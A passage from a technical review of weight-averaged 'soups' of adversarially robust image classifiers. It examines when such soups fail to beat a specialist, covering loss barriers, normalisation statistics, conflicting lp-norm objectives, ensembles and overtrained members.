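Croce and Hein also took networks trained against one norm and fine-tuned them using only attacks in another. In the most striking result, a WideResNet-70-16 trained against $l_\infty$ withstood $l_1$ attacks on only 8.1% of CIFAR-10 pictures, and three epochs of $l_1$ training raised this to 70.2%. The best $l_1$ specialist published until then scored 60.3%, but the comparison is uneven because that specialist was a ResNet-18 trained without extra data.

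A fairer comparison, between two ancestors of the same size, suggests that an ancestor's initial robustness to a new attack is a poor guide to how good a specialist it will become. Before fine-tuning, the $l_2$-trained WideResNet-70-16 scored 34.6% under $l_1$ attacks, while the other network scored 8.1%. After the same fine-tuning, the $l_2$-trained network reached 68.9%, slightly less than the other.

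A network with a history of training against another norm sometimes beats one that trained against the target norm throughout.

| Network | Fine-tuning | Score under the new attack | Trained against that attack from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | $l_1$ to $l_2$ | 69.8% | 68.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | $l_1$ to $l_\infty$ | 44.2% | 48.1% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | $l_\infty$ to $l_2$ | 41.5% | 40.5% |
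| ResNet-50, ImageNet | $l_2$ to $l_\infty$ | 31.5% | 29.8% |

The last row is the only one where $l_2$ training appears to have helped against $l_\infty$ attacks, and the $l_\infty$ specialist in that comparison was weak. Another ResNet-50 in the same paper, trained against $l_\infty$ with a different recipe, scored 36.7%. The ImageNet $l_2$ specialist in the third row was also at a disadvantage, because it was trained at a radius of 3 but tested at 2.

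These differences of one or two points are probably larger than most of the soups' gains, so whether a soup beats "the $l_2$ specialist" can depend on which network is called the specialist. A soup on CIFAR-10 should be compared under $l_2$ attacks with the strongest of $\theta_2$, $\theta_{\infty \to 2}$ and $\theta_{1 \to 2}$.

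## When does the soup fail to beat the specialist?

A soup can do worse than its specialist because the members' parameters don't fit together, because their objectives conflict, because one member contributes no robustness, or because a member trained for too long. These causes have different effects. When the parameters don't fit, for example, accuracy collapses even on unperturbed images, which every member can classify. Most of the evidence comes from networks joined by a trained curve, or from soups that had nothing to do with attacks, so it applies only indirectly to soups of $l_p$-robust models.

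### Parameters that don't fit together

The usual measure of a poor fit is the loss barrier. For two networks with parameters $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ and about the same loss $L$, Crisostomi defines it as

$$\max_{0 \le t \le 1} L\big((1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B\big) \;-\; \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L(\theta_A) + L(\theta_B)\big).$$

If the barrier is zero, the loss on the line never rises above the average of the two ends. The members of an adversarial soup usually have quite different losses under a given attack, and then the formula misleads. Suppose the specialist's loss is 1.0, the other model's is 2.0, and the loss rises evenly between them. The formula gives a barrier of $2.0 - 1.5 = 0.5$, although the line has no hump. Subtracting the value expected from an even rise solves the problem:

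$$\max_{0 \le t \le 1} \Big\{ L\big((1-t)\,\theta_A + t\,\theta_B\big) - \big[(1-t)\,L(\theta_A) + t\,L(\theta_B)\big] \Big\}.$$

In the example this barrier is zero, as it is for every upward-bending parabola, including those on which no soup between the members wins. So having no barrier isn't enough for a soup to beat its specialist. A soup can still win when there is a barrier, since Kiss and colleagues found small gains near the ends of lines with a large barrier in the middle.

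In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) give the clearest example of models poorly suited to weight averaging. They trained two vision transformers separately on ImageNet, one on ordinary images and one against $l_\infty$ attacks with a radius of 4/255, then averaged their weights.

| Share of the ordinary network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under $l_\infty$ attacks |
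|---|---|---|
| none | 76.9% | 56.2% |
| 10% | 28.7% | 8.6% |
| 20% | 1.4% | 0.1% |
| 50% | 0.1% | below 0.1% |
| 90% | 78.6% | below 0.1% |
| all | 82.6% | 0% |

Guessing at random among ImageNet's 1,000 classes would score 0.1%, so the equal mixture has lost nearly all of both networks' accuracy. Mixing a tenth of the ordinary network into the robust one lowers clean accuracy by 48 points, while mixing a tenth of the robust network into the ordinary one lowers it by only 4. This may be because the ordinary network has larger weights, so that a tenth of it is a bigger disturbance.

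Combining the networks' predictions works well. An output ensemble of an ordinary and a robust network reached 82.86% clean accuracy, slightly more than the ordinary network alone. This suggests that running a failed soup's members as an ensemble is an easy way to diagnose the failure. If the ensemble does well and the soup is close to chance, averaging the weights caused the failure.

### Barriers that appear only under attack

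A soup can also lose its robustness while still classifying clean pictures well. In *Bridging Mode Connectivity in Loss Landscapes and Adversarial Robustness*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020) joined pairs of separately trained CIFAR-10 networks by curves of the kind Wang and colleagues used later. They paired two ordinary networks, an ordinary network with a robust one, and two networks trained against $l_\infty$ attacks. They trained each curve on unperturbed pictures for 100 epochs, then attacked nine networks along it with a ten-step $l_\infty$ attack.

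None of the three pairs had a barrier in the loss on clean pictures, but all three had one in the loss under attack. Even on the curve between the two robust networks, every network tested was less robust than the network at either end.

The loss under attack can rise while the clean loss stays level because the two depend on different things. For a small perturbation $\delta$ of a picture $x$,

$$L(x + \delta) \approx L(x) + \nabla_x L(x) \cdot \delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top} H(x)\,\delta,$$

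where the matrix $H(x)$ describes how sharply the loss bends as the picture changes. Two networks can have the same clean loss $L(x)$ and very different values of $H(x)$. Zhao and colleagues found that the largest eigenvalue of $H(x)$, which gives the sharpest bend in any direction, rose and fell along the curve almost in step with the loss under attack.

This looks like bad news for soups, but the training of the curve could account for much of it. The midpoint of such a curve is

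$$\tfrac{1}{4}\,\theta_1 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\theta_c + \tfrac{1}{4}\,\theta_2,$$

so half of it is $\theta_c$, the set of parameters that the experimenters trained to shape the curve. Here $\theta_c$ had learned only from unperturbed pictures, with nothing to make it keep the robustness of its neighbours. When Zhao and colleagues trained the curve on attacked pictures instead, the barrier between the two robust networks disappeared. The one between the ordinary and the robust network remained.

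*Optimizing Mode Connectivity via Neuron Alignment* at first found barriers in both clean and robust accuracy along curves between robust networks on CIFAR-100, even though training used attacked pictures throughout. The main cause was the order of the units. To fix this, the paper pairs the units of the two networks so that their responses to a few thousand training pictures correlate as highly as possible. Kiss and colleagues compared the units' weights instead.

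After alignment, the barrier in clean accuracy was small or absent, and the barrier in robust accuracy was much smaller than before. For a ResNet32, the midpoint of the aligned curve beat the ends by 5.3 points in clean accuracy and 1.3 points in robust accuracy. A ten-layer network also improved on both measures at the midpoint, but without alignment no point on its curve beat the ends. For GoogLeNet, a much wider network, the better models were near the ends with or without alignment. Its curves overfitted so badly that training had to stop after about 20 epochs.

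The gain of 1.3 points is larger than the likely gain of the CIFAR-10 soup with $w = 0.9$, even though both endpoint networks were trained against the same kind of attack. So two robust networks can lead to a more robust third without any training against a second norm. However, $\theta_c$ makes up half of the midpoint and was itself adversarially trained, so the result doesn't show how much of the gain comes from averaging and how much from training an additional network in a good region of weight space.

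Poor fit is mainly a risk when averaging specialists from different training runs, such as $\theta_\infty$ and $\theta_2$, and much less of a risk when averaging a base model with a briefly fine-tuned copy of it.

### Outdated normalisation statistics

Averaging can damage a network even when the units match. A batch-normalisation layer turns a unit's value $x$ into

$$y = g\,\frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + c,$$

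where $g$ and $c$ are trained parameters, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of $x$ recorded during training. Averaging the records of two networks doesn't give the correct record for their soup.

To see why, suppose a unit's values have the same standard deviation $s$ in both networks, with a correlation of $\rho$ across pictures. In the first layer, the value in the soup is the weighted average of the two values, so its variance is

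$$s^2\,\big[1 - 2w(1-w)(1-\rho)\big].$$

For an equal mixture with $\rho = 0.4$, the variance is $0.7s^2$ and the standard deviation is about $0.84s$. The averaged record still gives $s$, so the layer divides by too large a number and passes on a signal 16% too weak. If every layer weakened the signal by the same factor, about 17% of its strength would remain after ten layers.

*REPAIR* (2022) names this effect variance collapse and corrects it by rescaling each unit. As *PopulAtion Parameter Averaging (PAPA)* (2023) explains, the correction gives every unit in the mixture the mean and spread that one would expect from its members:

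$$\text{mean} = w\mu_1 + (1-w)\mu_2, \qquad \text{standard deviation} = w\sigma_1 + (1-w)\sigma_2.$$

*REPAIR* cut the barrier between two separately trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 from 16% to 1.5% after their units were aligned. Most of the barrier came from incorrectly scaled activations rather than incompatible knowledge. The method extends the older, simpler remedy that Pan used, which is to recompute the normalization statistics.

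The soup with $w = 0.9$ should be affected much less. If $\rho$ is 0.9, the signal shrinks by about 1% per layer and 9% over ten layers, which wouldn't ruin a network. It might still lower the score by a few tenths of a point, enough to hide a gain of a quarter of a point. Networks with layer normalisation, such as the ImageNet transformer, compute new statistics for each image, so they have no stored statistics that could become outdated.

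For robust networks, we also have to choose whether to record the new statistics on clean or attacked pictures. Rebuffi and colleagues trained a ResNet-50 on both kinds at once. The network was as robust with shared statistics but separate values of $g$ and $c$ for each kind as it was with completely separate layers, but it lost nearly all its robustness when everything was shared. So the choice of pictures probably matters less than recording the statistics again at all.

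### Objectives that conflict

When Wang and colleagues joined an $l_\infty$ and an $l_2$ network by a curve trained on clean pictures, most of the robustness disappeared. Training the curve on clean pictures is enough to explain this loss without a conflict between the norms, because Zhao and colleagues had found a similar loss between two networks trained against the *same* norm.

The curves trained under attack are more informative. The table gives accuracy under plain projected gradient descent. MSD is the form of joint training that combines steps in several norms into one perturbation.

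| Network | $l_\infty$ attacks | $l_2$ attacks, radius 1 |
|---|---|---|
| $l_\infty$ specialist | 49.03% | 29.66% |
| MSD against $l_\infty$ and $l_2$ | 48.57% | 45.92% |
| Best point on a curve trained against both | 48.19% | 48.63% |
| Best point after a second round | 48.89% | 49.03% |
| Best point after two rounds with $l_1$ added | 46.21% | 51.86% |

Defending against $l_2$ attacks lowered these networks' accuracy under $l_\infty$ attacks by 0.1 to 0.8 points and raised it under $l_2$ attacks by 16 to 19 points. The 0.1-point drop may be noise. If the results of the specialist and a point on the curve differ on 15% of 10,000 test pictures, the standard error of the difference is about 0.4 points. The two norms seem to conflict very little, so a soup might be able to beat the specialist, although none of these networks did.

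Adding $l_1$ attacks made the conflict clearer. The best point on the curve lost another 2.7 points under $l_\infty$ attacks, and the network trained with MSD fell from 48.57% to 40.14%. These drops are consistent with Tramèr and Boneh's argument that $l_\infty$ and $l_1$ favour different features.

None of the points on these curves is a plain average of two specialists. The best point of the second round was at $t = 0.71$, where the curve's formula gives

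$$0.08\,\theta_1 + 0.41\,\theta_c + 0.50\,\theta_2.$$

The $l_\infty$ end, $\theta_1$, makes up only 8% of this network, while $\theta_c$, which had trained against both attacks, makes up 41%. Even the $l_2$ end, $\theta_2$, was a point on the first curve before its last 50 epochs of training. So the network falls only 0.14 points short mostly because of further joint training.

On the curve that Wang and colleagues trained in 2024 for $l_\infty$ and $l_1$, the best single network scored 44.88% under $l_\infty$ attacks from AutoAttack, 1.1 points less than the specialist. Under projected gradient descent, the gap was 2.5 points. AutoAttack, the stronger attack, lowered the specialist's score by 3.0 points and the other network's by only 1.7. More than half of the gap under projected gradient descent therefore came from using a weak attack. The 2023 results have the same weakness because those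 curves were not tested with AutoAttack.

The 2023 soups also failed to beat the $l_\infty$ specialist when it was combined with an $l_1$ network, but Croce and colleagues tried only interpolations between the two. If the objectives conflict, moving the specialist's weights slightly towards the $l_1$ network should reduce $l_\infty$ robustness, and moving them slightly away should increase it. A winning soup would then give the specialist a weight above 1, as the winning soup with $l_2$ did on ImageNet. The result rules out a win only at the interpolation weights they tried, so extrapolation might still win.

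### Averaging predictions instead

Single networks from the 2024 curve lost to the specialist, but an ensemble of five beat it, scoring 49.33% under AutoAttack. Wang and colleagues averaged the outputs of five networks from a stretch of the curve where every network scored at least 37% under $l_\infty$ attacks and 43% under $l_1$ attacks. In an ensemble, no single network has to satisfy both objectives equally well, and the networks' parameters don't have to be compatible.

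The scores warrant some caution for two reasons. Going from one network to three lowered the score by 2 points, while going from three to five raised it by about 6.5, and there is no obvious reason for the dip. The ensemble of five also lost 6 points when AutoAttack replaced projected gradient descent, twice as much as the specialist lost, so an even stronger attack might lower the ensemble's score further.

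The comparison also lacks a control. An ensemble of five networks trained only against $l_\infty$ would probably also beat a single one, since ensembles usually improve on their members. The experiment therefore gives no reason to think that mixing *norms* helped against $l_\infty$ attacks. One could also run a larger specialist with the computation that five networks need.

### A member with no robustness

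Rebuffi and colleagues found a way to average a robust and a non-robust model without the collapse they saw in separately trained networks. They trained one transformer on clean and attacked pictures together, minimising

$$\alpha\,L(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\max_{\delta \in \Delta_\infty(x)} L(\theta, x + \delta, y).$$

When the two kinds of picture shared all parameters, the network had no robustness. In the next version, each kind had its own classification token, a list of 768 numbers that the transformer processes along with the picture. The other 86 million parameters stayed shared. With $\alpha = 0.4$, this network reached 83.76% clean accuracy with the clean token and 52.19% robust accuracy with the robust token.

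A soup of this network averages only the two tokens. As the share of the clean token grew, clean accuracy rose smoothly and robust accuracy fell. Sharing nearly all the parameters removed the barrier but not the trade-off. The paper reports no mixture of the tokens that was more robust than the robust token alone.

Averaging the predictions made with the two tokens, as an ensemble, generally kept more clean accuracy than the soup for a given level of robustness, but it required running the network twice. With the two tokens weighted equally, clean accuracy was 83.24% for the ensemble and 81.49% for the soup.

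The only gain in robustness came from extrapolation. With a share of $-0.05$ for the clean token, robust accuracy rose from 52.19% to 52.26%, or about 35 of the 50,000 validation images. Going slightly past the clean token, away from the robust one, raised clean accuracy by a similar amount, from 83.76% to 83.81%. Both gains are tiny, and Rebuffi and colleagues present them as an anecdote. But the robustness gain is consistent with the 2023 soups of the same architecture on ImageNet, where moving away from the $l_2$ network also helped. Moving away from any less robust related model may help a little on ImageNet, whatever that model had learned.

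Whether the soup wins here depends on which specialist it is compared with. The extrapolated soup beat its own robust member, but a transformer of the same design trained only on attacked pictures scored 56.19%, about 4 points more than the soup. The robust and clean tokens both relied on shared parameters that had to serve two purposes, which left plenty of room to improve on them.

A clean copy made by fine-tuning behaves similarly. Croce and colleagues fine-tuned their robust ImageNet transformer on unperturbed pictures and mixed the copy with the original, which smoothly traded robust accuracy for clean accuracy. The robust network has to be trained first, because briefly fine-tuning an ordinary network on adversarial examples works poorly. Zhu and colleagues' experiment with a single carefully chosen layer is the exception to this trade-off, gaining about 0.3 points of robust accuracy.

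### Members that trained for too long

Longer fine-tuning generally improved the ImageNet soups of Croce and colleagues, but it doesn't necessarily widen a soup's lead over the specialist. If it adds two points to the specialist and one to the soup, the lead shrinks by a point.

Longer training also moves the second member further from the base model, but distance alone shouldn't change the best possible gain. Take the parabola used earlier, with robust error $E_0 - bt + at^2$ at share $t$. If fine-tuning goes twice as far in the same direction, the error becomes

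$$E_0 - 2bt + 4at^2.$$

The best share halves, from $b/2a$ to $b/4a$, and the gain stays at $b^2/4a$. An experimenter who searches finely enough will find the same soup at a different mixing weight. Longer training can reduce the best gain only by changing the direction or by moving the model so far that the parabola no longer holds. If the mixing weights are fixed, however, distance matters because the harm grows with its square.

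In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) ran a more systematic test on language models. They fine-tuned models of 0.8, 2 and 4 billion parameters separately for five purposes, including mathematics and code. For each fine-tuned model, they found the training step with the lowest loss on held-out data and saved versions trained for between a quarter and five times that number of steps. Then they merged versions trained for the same multiple of their lowest-loss step.

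Equal-weight averages worked best when the members had trained for only 25% to 75% of their best length. At five times the best length, these averages lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy, and as much as 45 points on single subjects such as mathematics. The loss barrier between pairs of members grew steadily with training but stayed moderate, so the members hadn't become completely incompatible.

A method named TIES behaved differently. It discards the smallest changes from fine-tuning, chooses one direction for each parameter that rose in some members and fell in others, and averages the changes that remain. Its merged models were best when the members had trained past their best length, scoring 2.5 to 8.7 points higher than merges of members at their best. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that overtrained members contain more useful knowledge but also more noise, much of which TIES removes. The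 evidence is mixed, since they also cite a 2025 study by Horoi and colleagues in which overtraining harmed merges of smaller models, including TIES merges.

These results are compatible with those of 2023. The ImageNet fine-tunings were short, so the members were probably undertrained and would have improved with more training. The CIFAR-10 members were closer to their best training length, since Croce and colleagues kept the most robust checkpoint of each. Training far beyond that point would probably make a plain average worse, because robust overfitting would weaken the members and move their weights apart.

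The comparison is limited because the language models had learned different subjects and were merged five at a time with fixed, equal weights, while the image classifiers had learned the same labels under different attacks and could be merged with any weights. The best merged language models also closed most, but not all, of the gap to the single-subject models. Nobody appears to have systematically varied the length of fine-tuning for soups of $l_p$-robust networks and measured the gain over the specialist each time.

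### Conditions, outcomes and evidence

| Condition | Observed outcome | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average of separately trained ordinary and robust networks | Clean and robust accuracy collapse, even with a 10% share | Strong: one pair, but losses of almost 50 points |
| Separately trained robust networks, curve trained on clean pictures | Robustness falls between the ends | Moderate for curves, weak for soups: the curve's own training may be the cause |
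| Separately trained robust networks, units aligned, curve trained under attack | Barrier much smaller, midpoint up to 1.3 points more robust than the ends | Moderate: several architectures, but not a plain average |
| Outdated batch-normalisation statistics | Large loss of accuracy, mostly reversible | Strong for clean accuracy, untested for soups of different norms |
| $l_\infty$ with $l_2$, curve trained against both | 0.1 to 0.8 points below the $l_\infty$ specialist | Weak: small differences, weak attack, larger $l_2$ radius than in the 2023 soups |
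| $l_\infty$ with $l_1$ | No win by interpolation; best curve network 1.1 points below the specialist | Moderate: two kinds of experiment agree, extrapolation untested |
| Robust model mixed with a clean-trained relative | Smooth trade-off; 0.07 points gained by extrapolation | Strong for the trade-off, very weak for the gain |
| Members trained far past their best length | Plain averages lose 14 to 23 points | Strong for the language models tested, indirect for robust classifiers |
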